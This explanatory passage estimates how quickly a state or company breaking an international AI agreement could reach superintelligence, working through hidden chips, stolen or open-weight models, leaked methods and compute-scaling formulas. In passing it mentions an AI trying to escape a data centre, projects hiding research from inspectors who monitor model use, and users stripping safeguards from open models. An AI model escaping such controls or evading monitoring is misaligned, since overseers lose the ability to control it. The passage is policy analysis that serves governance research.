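The United States could legally do much of this. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and requisition resources, including the means of generating power. It invoked the act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. Large new power stations have usually taken about five years to build. Epoch AI suggests that a national project could instead take over the output of existing power stations near a data centre and let the rest of the grid make up the loss. A company would have to wait in the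 queue or persuade its government to help.

Epoch AI's figure of 27 million H100e included purchases up to the end of 2027, but a state can only requisition chips that have already been made. A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips, could cut off the supply of new ones. The figure is also out of date. The world had about 22 million H100e by the end of 2025 and has added more since, so a national project could now be larger than Epoch AI expected.

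Some of the compute a country uses is in other countries. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out chips abroad that Chinese firms use through the cloud, a practice American rules generally permitted at the time. The host country can cut off a defector's access to such chips as soon as it learns of the defection, so counting them in China's stock for an open breakout would overstate how much compute China could keep using.

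### Models

A defector that already has a strong model can skip the training run and put copies to work immediately. The simplest way to have one is to keep a model from before the agreement. Most proposals let people keep using existing models, and a company that had to give up its weights could secretly keep a copy.

The head start from existing models therefore depends on how advanced they are when the deal begins. In a reply to readers, one of Plan A's authors said covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal started deep into an intelligence explosion, for instance once AI had fully automated coding. In the scenario, the deal starts about a year before that point. The author thought this timing made the danger look small, and that starting significantly earlier would be better still.

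A defector without a good model could steal one. In testimony to a US congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) said that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently but were growing. The leading models have begun to provide an advantage in cyberattacks. Anthropic has not let outsiders freely test its Mythos model, so China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. A theft from a company that makes leading models could also yield thousands of unpatched software vulnerabilities that its models have found.

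Plan A includes strong protection against theft. Alexander writes that network connections to the licensed data centres would be so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and that guards would search people for storage devices. These measures might stop a spy or an AI trying to escape, but they would protect less against a defector that runs the data centre itself and can copy the weights out, as in Davidson's example of an open breakout.

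A defector could start with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind the best closed models. The pause proposal of September 2026 put the gap at six to eight months. Either way, a defector can start less than a year behind the leaders without stealing anything, and no agreement can recall copies people have already downloaded. But these estimates measure the gap in months of progress at the leaders' pace, so a covert project with a thirtieth of a leading company's chips could need much longer than four months to close it.

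For this reason, Plan A opposes publishing the weights of the strongest future models, though it calls for the research itself to be public. A covert project could use open weights to attempt an intelligence explosion, according to the plan as quoted in *Executive summary*, a blogger's outline of it. A user can also easily remove the safeguards that make an open model refuse dangerous requests.

Distillation copies some of a model's ability without its weights. A developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The White House has accused China of copying American AI on an industrial scale. In the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, the presidential adviser Michael Kratsios says some supposedly open models come from "malicious exploitation" of American work. He does not estimate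 how much time or compute the copying saved.

If an agreement kept strong models on sale, a defector could still train its own model on their answers, a method called distillation. This would mostly help the defector catch up with what the agreement already allows, since a distilled model does not usually become much better than the original. To go further, the defector would need its own chips and methods.

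### Methods

Davidson argues that a defector could gain a large advantage almost instantly by using all the published methods that Plan A's consortium had banned.

The plan acknowledges that published ideas would reach covert projects, and that any such project would immediately get a new approach to AI. The hope is that there will be fewer such discoveries, because companies that must publish their methods can't profit from keeping them secret. One reader doubted this. Google researchers openly published the transformer, the model design on which OpenAI and Anthropic later built their businesses, and many earlier advances were public too. If researchers keep making discoveries without a commercial advantage, many banned methods could accumulate.

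New methods can also make old models more dangerous. Another reader worried that people would apply newly published methods to open-weight models downloaded before the deal. Anyone may legally possess both, so a defector would need only enough chips to run the additional training.

Some methods are easier to copy than others. Anyone can read about a new model design or a better way of adjusting weights and try it. A huge library of practice tasks for training AI, or software fitted closely to one type of chip, is harder to copy. Plan A would encourage companies to work on methods that are hard to copy. Davidson similarly suggests that developers could design their software and chips together, so that the best software ran very inefficiently on the chips a covert project was likely to have.

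Methods that work only at large scale would also help a covert project less. A new model design might need a tenth of the usual compute in a very large training run but save nothing in a run a thousand times smaller. Another method might require a huge model to write training material for other models, and a project that cannot run the huge model could not use that method.

One reader of Plan A suggested, without giving a source, that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale. Suppose that were true, and that ten years of published research made the largest projects 1,000 times more efficient, a gain of three orders of magnitude. A small project would get only a tenth of that gain, 0.3 orders of magnitude, and would become about twice as efficient. A state that seized its declared data centres would get the full factor of 1,000.

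This protection is limited by the size of the "small" project, which would have 500,000 H100e, about three-quarters as much compute as xAI had at the end of 2025. In 100 days it could do a training run of about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 14 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, the largest run known in July 2025. Most methods that leading companies used in 2025 would therefore also work for the project. Only methods that need the much larger runs that become possible around 2030 would be out of its reach.

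### Staff

A defector also needs people who know how to use all this. Lohn lists the tacit knowledge involved in training models among the things China may want to steal. This is what experienced researchers know but have not written down, such as how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. Epoch AI illustrates why it matters with GPT-4.5, which took more time and human effort to train than OpenAI had expected. A defector that stole the weights of GPT-4.5 would still have to learn how to train its successor.

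Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so a large state could probably find enough of them for one project. A state can also offer researchers money and protection from foreign prosecution. A company that defects against its own government's wishes can offer less protection, and its employees can resign or report the company.

AI systems could do some of the work instead. Plan A allows AI as capable as the best human experts, and a covert project that could borrow these systems would hardly need human researchers. But according to the comment that estimated covert projects would have 30 times less compute, using the permitted models for AI research undetected would be very hard, because inspectors would monitor what people asked the models to do. The project would have to run its own models on its own chips. That would leave fewer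 chips for experiments and training, so adding AI researchers would slow both down.

A reader pointed out that even the hidden chips might support a vast workforce with the right software. Assuming a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the reader estimated that 1.5 million H100e could match 1.5 to 6 million brains. Nobody knows how to write software that efficient. A reply to a similar worry in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden improvements of this kind have rarely happened with much less compute than the leaders have. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and according to the reply, there is no reason to expect a deal to make success more likely.

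### The starting positions compared

The table's 2030 and 2040 figures come from applying Plan A's national shares to a world stock of 400 million H100e in early 2030. The 2040 figures also depend on the plan's growth rates and are much less certain.

| Defector | Chips (H100e) | Models and methods | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | Retained, open or stolen models; published methods that work at its scale | Whether the stock is too small to be typical |
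| Chinese covert project, AI Futures Project's estimate | Median 1.5 million; 80% interval about 400,000 to 5.6 million | The same | How well governments trace chips |
| One leading company just before a deal | Perhaps 15 to 45 million | Its own best models and unpublished methods | Whether its government would stop or protect it |
| China, open breakout in early 2030 | 32 million | Its companies' models and all published methods | Whether it can keep the use of its declared chips |
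| United States, open breakout in early 2030 | 320 million | The strongest models and all published methods | The same |
| China, open breakout in 2040 | 800 billion (200 billion to 3.2 trillion) | Models at the level of the best human experts; ten years of barred methods | Whether compute grows as planned, and whether rivals destroy it |
| United States, open breakout in 2040 | 1.4 trillion (350 billion to 5.6 trillion) | The same | The same |
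| Either country after both destroy the other's data centres | Reserves only: 80% American, 8% Chinese, 12% others | Any weights and methods copied out in time | The total size of the reserves |

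## How extra compute speeds up AI research

In early 2030 the United States would have about 200 times as many chips as the median covert project in China, but an American breakout would probably not be 200 times as fast. Research also depends on people, data and ideas, and some of the work takes weeks however many chips a project has. To estimate breakout time from a stock of chips, analysts need a rule for how much research speeds up as compute grows.

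### Where the chips go

The compute available for inference determines how many AI researchers can work at once. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's chips could run 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. The chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and models produce roughly 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person a working day. The leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's models. It also counts all of OpenAI's inference, including what now serves customers.

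Experiments take the largest share of research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development compute on experiments in 2024 and 10% on final training runs. With more chips, a project can test more ideas at once and test them on models closer in size to the one it plans to build.

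More chips also allow a larger final training run, which produces a more capable model that can do better research. All three uses share the same chips, so doing more of one means doing less of the others unless the software improves.

### The feedback loop

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems that do AI research improve the software they run on. This feedback loop needs no new chips, so even a covert project cut off from suppliers could start it. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a slower loop, in which better AI earns money that buys more chips, but a covert project could hardly sell its AI openly.

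Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of the software, roughly how much capability a project gets from each unit of compute.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A improves.
- E is the amount of research labour, human or AI.
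- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they often duplicate each other's work, λ is lower.
- β (beta) measures how much harder improvement becomes. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage rate at which the same researchers can improve it.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software quality (A) then doubles research labour (E), because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers or run better ones. The percentage growth rate of A is therefore proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which economists usually write as r > 1, where r = λ/β. If r = 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls.

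Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who estimated r for three fields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, high enough for acceleration, but two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1. With the average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months.

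A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although large teams usually waste some effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025) cap λ at 1 in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* With λ at 1 and the same r, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, so progress would still accelerate, but more gently.

The bigger difficulty in estimating breakout time is that all the historical data come from years when compute was growing fast. Some of the progress credited to good research may have been possible only because developers kept getting more chips. Chan and colleagues accept that, if so, r would be lower for a developer whose compute was fixed or growing slowly, as a covert project's would be. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and others that better methods for the main stage of training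 cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale.

There are also reasons to think the estimates of r are too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. They also count AI researchers without accounting for their ability, and a thousand mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would.

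### The compute exponent

The equation describes one project over time. To compare two projects with different stocks of chips, the estimates use a simpler rule:

research time is proportional to C^(−a)

Here C is the project's compute and a is the compute exponent. If a were 1, a project with a tenth of the chips would take ten times as long. If a were 0, the number of chips would make no difference.

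The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post listing research the project would like to see, gives a best guess that an intelligence explosion would be six times slower with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the slowdown is a power of the reduction in compute, the exponent is about 0.78, with an interval of 0.54 to 0.90. Davidson uses a factor of about five in his criticism of *Plan A*, which gives an exponent of 0.70. He attributes that figure to the same project, so it is not an independent estimate.

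Small differences in the exponent matter little when compute changes by a factor of ten, but they matter a great deal over the range of compute that Plan A would create. The last two columns apply the rule to a covert project with a thirtieth of a leading company's compute and to a defector with 10,000 times its previous compute.

| Slowdown from 10 times less compute | Exponent | Slowdown from 30 times less | Speed-up from 10,000 times more |
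|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (low end) | 0.54 | 6 | 150 |
| 5 (Davidson) | 0.70 | 11 | 625 |
| 6 (AI Futures Project, best guess) | 0.78 | 14 | 1,300 |
| 8 (high end) | 0.90 | 22 | 4,100 |

An example helps to explain why the best guess is closer to 1 than to 0. If a project loses nine-tenths of its chips, its research effort falls, though perhaps by less than a factor of ten. But it also has only a tenth of the compute for training, so it needs better software than a larger project to reach the same capability, and the last improvements are the hardest to find.

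If research effort varies as compute to the power ε (epsilon), these two effects together give:

a = (ε + β) / (1 + β)

If β is close to 1, as in the estimates above, an exponent of 0.78 corresponds to an ε of about 0.55. Cutting compute by a factor of ten then cuts research effort by a factor of only about 3.6, but the project takes about six times as long because it also needs better software to make up for the missing chips. If improvements never got harder to find (β = 0), the project would take about 3.6 times as long. If they got harder extremely quickly, software could not make up for the missing chips at all, and the project would take ten times as long.

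The rule rests on several assumptions:

- Both projects start with the same models and methods and are trying to reach the same level of AI.
- The smaller project cuts its AI researchers, experiments and training runs in the same proportion.
- Neither project gains or loses chips along the way.
- Training is continuous, so a project never has to start a new model from nothing. If it did, a shortage of chips would hurt more than the rule suggests.
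- The exponent is the same at every scale.

Nobody has tested the assumption that each tenfold increase in compute brings the same benefit, and it might not hold over four successive increases. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of a company losing nine-tenths of its compute. Davidson applies the same relationship to increases in compute, over a far larger range, to calculate what a defector could do with the chips of 2040.

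Most of the project's uncertainty about the factor of six comes from the current rate of software progress, which is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from threefold to tenfold a year.

### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion doubt that millions of AI researchers would help much. They argue that most ideas in AI fail, and that the only way to find out which work is to train models with them. Once every chip is running a well-chosen experiment, another million AI researchers would only add to the experiments waiting for chips.

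Davidson replied to this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first puts the sceptical argument into a formula that economists use for factories:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour. The weight α (alpha) reflects how much compute matters relative to labour, and Davidson sets it at one half. The important term is ρ (rho), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and compute is fixed, the pace of progress has a limit that even an infinite number of perfect researchers could not exceed.

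Economists estimate that ρ is about −0.4 for American manufacturing. If it were the same for AI research, software could never improve more than six times as fast as it does today. Most estimates for ordinary industries lie between −1.2 and −0.15, which gives limits from about twice to 100 times today's pace.

Davidson thinks these figures make compute look like more of a bottleneck than it is. Economists estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. Their data also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers cleverer or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

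He also argues that experiments are the true input, and a project can run more of them on the same chips as its software improves. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and these need more compute as the models grow. The number of such experiments that the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, but software progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against the view that labour cannot replace large experiments at all. It's weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because companies were hiring quickly over the same period and the extra researchers may have made up for the missing experiments.

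He also argues that the way research is done might change. Given time, firms reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of, and AI researchers could do this in days or weeks. They could stop failing experiments earlier, learn more from small ones, or write better tools for existing models. A bottleneck would have to block all of these routes.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts the speed limit at 32 times today's pace or higher. His estimate depends partly on his judgement, informed by talks with AI researchers, that a limit below ten times today's pace is implausible. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

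The limit is also sensitive to α. If companies spend their money sensibly, α should be close to compute's share of research costs, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that staff account for only about a third of the cost of developing a model. Setting α at two-thirds lowers the limit for a ρ of −0.2 from 32 to less than 8. Davidson's claim that the choice of ρ within his preferred range makes little difference in the early stages is only roughly true. With a thousand times as much labour, his formula gives research 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if it is 0, so a breakout could take three times as long in the first case.

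### The attempt to measure it

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well compute and researchers substitute for each other in AI research. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by buying much more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. If they kept the ratio about the same, each researcher probably needs a certain amount of compute and gains little from more.

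The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1/(1 − ρ) and measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and adding more of one can speed up progress without limit even if the other is fixed. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the fixed input caps the speed of progress.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. When they counted experiments close in size to the largest models, σ was −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Checks with different subsets and assumptions did not change either answer.

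| Estimate | σ | ρ | Fastest possible progress, relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, large experiments | about 0 | extremely negative | no faster |
| American manufacturing | 0.7 | −0.4 | 6 times |
| Forethought, low end | 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| Forethought, high end | 1 | 0 | no limit |
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | 0.61 | no limit |

In their equations, the raw-compute result means an intelligence explosion is possible as long as r is above 1. Under the large-experiment result, an explosion is possible only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider a negative β fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

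The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Companies do not publish how much compute they spend on research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they spent on training. The assumption comes from a single report about OpenAI in 2024, but the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments that year suggests that research used about nine times as much compute as training. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant. But assuming a constant ratio also means that the number of large experiments never changes in their data, which leaves almost no evidence for the second version's estimate of how companies respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

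Later models have not filled the gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves experimental compute to future research. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. They admit this would be expensive, and suggest asking managers how much faster they could go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

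Whether research is limited more by researchers or by compute for experiments affects how fast any defector could advance more than it affects how a large project compares with a small one. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a project with a tenth of the compute has about a tenth of the researchers and a tenth of the experiments. Its research effort is therefore smaller by roughly the same factor, whichever is scarcer. But if compute for experiments were a strong bottleneck, neither project could accelerate much on a fixed stock of chips, and a covert project could not buy enough chips to overcome the limit.

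### Steps that take calendar time

Some steps in AI research take time even with unlimited chips and researchers. A reader of Davidson's essay on Plan A gave the example of an attempt that takes a week to produce a result. With more compute, a project could run a thousand attempts in parallel, but it would still have to wait a week to learn from them. Another reader argued that today's models learn deep new skills only when developers retrain them, so even AI researchers that think a hundred times faster than people would have to wait for the next model to gain those skills.

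Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important of these delays. The longest now take three months or more. If every new generation of AI needed a three-month run, the loop could repeat at most four times a year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this as a delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity. A project could shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by using methods that reach the same capability with less training. Chan and colleagues do not know how much time either could save, and found no direct evidence of how much such delays would slow an intelligence explosion.

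A fixed share gives the objection a simple form. Let f be the fraction of research time that compute cannot shorten, and let s be the speed-up of everything else:

overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If a fraction f of the work takes calendar time that extra compute can't shorten, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/f. For example, if 5% of the work is like this, the whole job can go at most 20 times as fast. The table applies this limit to Davidson's factor of five for each tenfold increase in compute.

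| Increase in compute | No fixed share | 1% fixed | 5% fixed | 20% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 100 times | 25 | 20 | 11 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 times | 625 | 86 | 19 | 5.0 |

The objection matters most for very large speed-ups. With 10,000 times more compute, a fixed share of just 1% cuts the speed-up from 625-fold to 86-fold. With a fixed share of 20%, almost all the benefit comes from the first hundredfold increase in compute.

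A covert project that would otherwise be 14 times slower than a leading company would still be more than 11 times slower if 20% of the leader's research time went to work that took both equally long, because the other 80% would take the covert project 14 times as long.

AI research may have an unusually low fixed share. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to speed up computer science and mathematics more than fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. The share could also fall during a breakout. AI researchers would have strong reason to redesign the slow steps, so a step that takes three months at first might later take a week. But each redesign would itself need testing, and the early tests would run at the old speed.

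### How strong the loop was in 2026

AI already does a large part of the work at the companies that build it. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Anthropic also compared how well its models and its researchers chose the next step in a project. The model it tested in April 2026 made the better choice 64% of the time, up from about half for the models it released in 2025.

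All these figures are self-reported, and they measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the staff it surveyed that year thought AI made them roughly four times as productive. Technical workers in a wider survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. These are also people's estimates of their own productivity, and an earlier METR experiment found that AI had slowed experienced programmers down.

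OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company evidently thinks this is a good use of chips that could have run experiments instead. But research has not necessarily sped up by anything close to a hundredfold.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without more compute or staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

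1. How much software progress the developer gets from extra research effort. They estimate this at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
2. How much each improvement in software raises capability. On their scale this is about 6.5.
3. How much each gain in capability raises research effort.

The loop sustains itself if the product of the factors is greater than 1. With the first two factors at 1 and 6.5, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

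To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. There was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers at the start of this period. If it now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). A self-sustaining loop would need 15% per point, or a ninefold gain over the period, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's range would give only 2% to 4% per point.

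The threshold is much less certain than the comparison suggests. It assumes that software efficiency triples every year, but one of the listed estimates is a tenfold increase. At that rate, the same research effort would yield about twice as much progress, and the threshold would fall to about 7%. Anthropic's fourfold gain would then meet it, though METR's would not. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise, since each new model seems to help researchers more than the last. Chan and colleagues also say that AI has not reached the threshold and is probably approaching it, but they rely on the same calculation.

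Even a self-sustaining loop might improve AI at only some tasks. Software can check automatically whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, so AI systems can practise these tasks without waiting for a person to check their work. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve quickly at such narrow tasks, including optimising AI itself, but slowly at work that is harder to check. A defector might then have extraordinary AI programmers and mathematicians but no comparable gain in weapons engineering or military planning.

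How much a small stock of chips helps a covert project also depends on how strong the loop is when the agreement begins. Below the threshold, a project with fixed compute would take longer to make each improvement than the last, unless it could add staff or chips. Above the threshold, it would still start slowly, but each improvement would come faster than the one before.

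## Worked estimates of the time to much stronger AI

To turn a stock of chips into a breakout time, an analyst needs two more numbers: how long the work would take a normal leading project, and how quickly research time falls as compute grows. The rule that combines them is:

T = T0 × (C0/C)^a

T0 is the time a project with compute C0 would need, C is the defector's compute, a is the compute exponent and T is the defector's breakout time. Every case here ends at superintelligence, so none of the times includes building weapons or an economy. Davidson's essay for Forethought gives speed-ups of 25 for 2033 and about 600 for 2040, and rough conclusions of "a couple of weeks" and "a single day". The other results are new calculations from published inputs.

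### Why one year is the starting figure

Davidson's example of a year is close to a published forecast. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* (April 2025) starts from an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Its median estimate of the time from there to superintelligence is about a year, with wide error margins, assuming no growth in training compute. The rule similarly assumes that neither project gains chips along the way.

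The AI Futures Project has since replaced the model behind that forecast. In a run of the newer model with Kokotajlo's settings, posted in an online discussion of Plan A, AI automates coding in 2030 and reaches superintelligence 1.33 years later. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, the same model predicts that AI will not automate coding until 2039 and will take well over five more years to reach superintelligence. T0 could therefore easily be five years instead of one, which would make every simple estimate below five times as long.

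T0 also depends on how capable the defector's AI is at the start. Plan A begins about a year before AI automates coding, so a project that hid its chips on the first day would also have to do that year's work. A state that broke out in 2040 would already have AI as good as the best human experts, and might have less than a year's work left.

### Open breakout in 2033

By the start of 2033, Plan A's world has about 100 times as much compute as in early 2030. Suppose a defector's own stock has grown by the same factor, and that each tenfold increase makes research five times as fast, as Davidson assumes:

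1. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases.
2. The speed-up is 5 × 5 = 25.
3. The breakout time is 365 / 25 = 14.6 days.

The AI Futures Project's best guess of six per tenfold change gives ten days. The low end of its 80% interval, 3.5, gives 30 days, and the high end, 8, gives just under 6 days.

The United States' share of the world's chips falls during the plan, so its stock would have grown less than a hundredfold. If the share had already dropped from 80% to its 2040 level of 35%, the American stock would be 44 times as large as in 2030, and breakout would take 26 days. Under these assumptions, the actual breakout time is between 15 and 26 days.

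Under Davidson's factor of five, his figure of a week for a secret project requires about 290 times the original compute. The world's stock of compute would reach that level in mid-2033 if it grew at Plan A's early rate.

### Open breakout in 2040

The world's compute grows another hundredfold by 2040, for a total of four tenfold increases. Each gives a fivefold speed-up, so the total speed-up is 5⁴ = 625 and a year's work takes 14 hours, which Davidson rounds to a day.

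But 10,000 is the growth in the whole world's compute. The American share falls from 80% in 2030 to 35% in 2040, so the American stock grows by 10,000 × 35/80 = 4,375 times. Raising this to the power of 0.70, the exponent implied by Davidson's factor, gives a speed-up of about 350 and a breakout time of 25 hours. China would have 20% of the world's compute in 2040, or 2,500 times what the United States had in 2030, and would need about 37 hours.

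| Speed-up per tenfold increase | 2033, 100 times the compute | 2040, 10,000 times | 2040, American share only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (low end) | 30 days | 2.4 days | 3.8 days |
| 5 (Davidson) | 15 days | 14 hours | 25 hours |
| 6 (best guess) | 10 days | 7 hours | 13 hours |
| 8 (high end) | 6 days | 2 hours | 4.5 hours |

The defector would have enough computing power. America's 1.4 trillion H100e could perform as many operations in three minutes as Epoch AI's imagined national project does in 100 days. But training updates the model in many small steps, each building on the last, so more chips cannot make them all happen at once.

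If 5% of the year's work takes calendar time that chips cannot shorten, the defector needs 18 days for that work alone. The totals become:

- 2033: 365 × (0.05 + 0.95/25) = 32 days
- 2040: 365 × (0.05 + 0.95/625) = 19 days

A further hundredfold increase in compute over seven years now shortens breakout by less than two weeks. Varying the exponent across its 80% interval also makes little difference now, giving 18 to 22 days for the American stock in 2040. If the fixed share were 20%, breakout would take about 12 weeks in 2033 and 10 or 11 weeks in 2040.

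Nobody has measured the fixed share, and 5% is only an example. But an estimate of hours can be right only if the share is close to zero. At 1%, a breakout in 2040 would still take more than four days. Davidson's estimate of a "couple of weeks" for 2033 is much easier to defend than his estimate of a day for 2040, because even a 5% share would only double the 2033 figure.

### A covert project

The covert project in Plan A's scenario has 500,000 H100e, against the 100 million that the world uses for AI research and development at the start of 2029. Applying the best guess of six per tenfold to this gap:

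1. A factor of 200 is about 2.3 tenfold reductions.
2. The slowdown is 6^2.3, or about 62.
3. If the explosion would have taken a year, it takes the covert project 62 years.

The estimate is much lower if covert projects would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies, as one of the modellers commented. A factor of 30 is about 1.5 tenfold reductions, which slows the intelligence explosion by a factor of 14, so it takes 14 years instead of one.

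| Compared with | Ratio of compute | Best guess | 80% interval for the exponent | Davidson's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research compute, 100 million H100e | 200 | 62 years | 18 to 120 years | 41 years |
| One leading company, about 15 million H100e | 30 | 14 years | 6 to 22 years | 11 years |

The covert project is equally fast in both rows, which differ only in what T0 means. An analyst gets 62 years only by assuming that all the world's research chips, working as one project, would need a year. But those chips belong to competing companies that keep their best methods to themselves, and forecasts of a year describe an intelligence explosion inside one company. The comparison with a single company is therefore better.

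Recent data also support a ratio closer to 30 than to 200. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total between them at the end of 2025, or under a tenth each on average. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's compute, but they used much of it to serve cloud customers or to choose what to show people in their feeds. A tenth of the world's 200 million H100e in 2029 would be 20 million, 40 times the covert project's stock, which gives a breakout time of 18 years. If the industry became more concentrated before 2029, the leading company would have more chips and the ratio would rise.

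The time needed also depends on the size of the hidden stock. Using the same company with 15 million H100e for comparison, a secret project with 1.5 million H100e, the AI Futures Project's median estimate, would need 6 years. With 5.6 million, the top of the estimated range, it would need about 2 years. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. If a government could gather all of those chips, it would need about 11 years.

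Fourteen years fits the AI Futures Project's conclusion that a covert project would need more than a decade, but both figures rest on the AI Futures Project's model of research. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team had differing intuitions about covert projects and still has "substantial uncertainty". The modeller who gave the ratio of 30 estimated about a 10% chance that a covert project would reach AI better than top human experts, undetected, before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by then.

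### Stolen weights and leaked methods

The 14-year estimate assumes that the covert project does all the work itself. If it stole a model that was already halfway there, measured in research time, it would need seven years. If it stole the result of another defector's completed intelligence explosion, it would need only the time to copy the files and set them up. No model of that second kind should exist while an agreement holds, so the danger from stolen weights depends on how far permitted AI has advanced and on whether anyone else has cheated.

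Leaked or published methods could have an equally large effect. Suppose researchers working legally publish improvements that make chips 30 times as productive, and the covert project can use every improvement. Its 500,000 H100e would then do the work of 15 million. If the gain applied to training, experiments and running AI researchers, breakout time would fall from 14 years to about one. A method might help with only one of these, in which case the time would fall less.

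The breakout time would also fall less if the methods worked well only at large scale. If nine-tenths of the gain, in orders of magnitude, depended on scale, the project's chips would become only 1.4 times as productive, and breakout would still take about 11 years.

The range from 1 to 11 years therefore depends largely on how well new methods work on a small budget. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats a related question, whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones, as central to the debate over a software intelligence explosion. If researchers need a lot of compute to see that an important method works, an explosion on a fixed stock of chips is less likely. The same need would slow a covert project's own discoveries. Published results could partly make up for this, since larger projects would already have run the tests and shown which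 methods were worth using.

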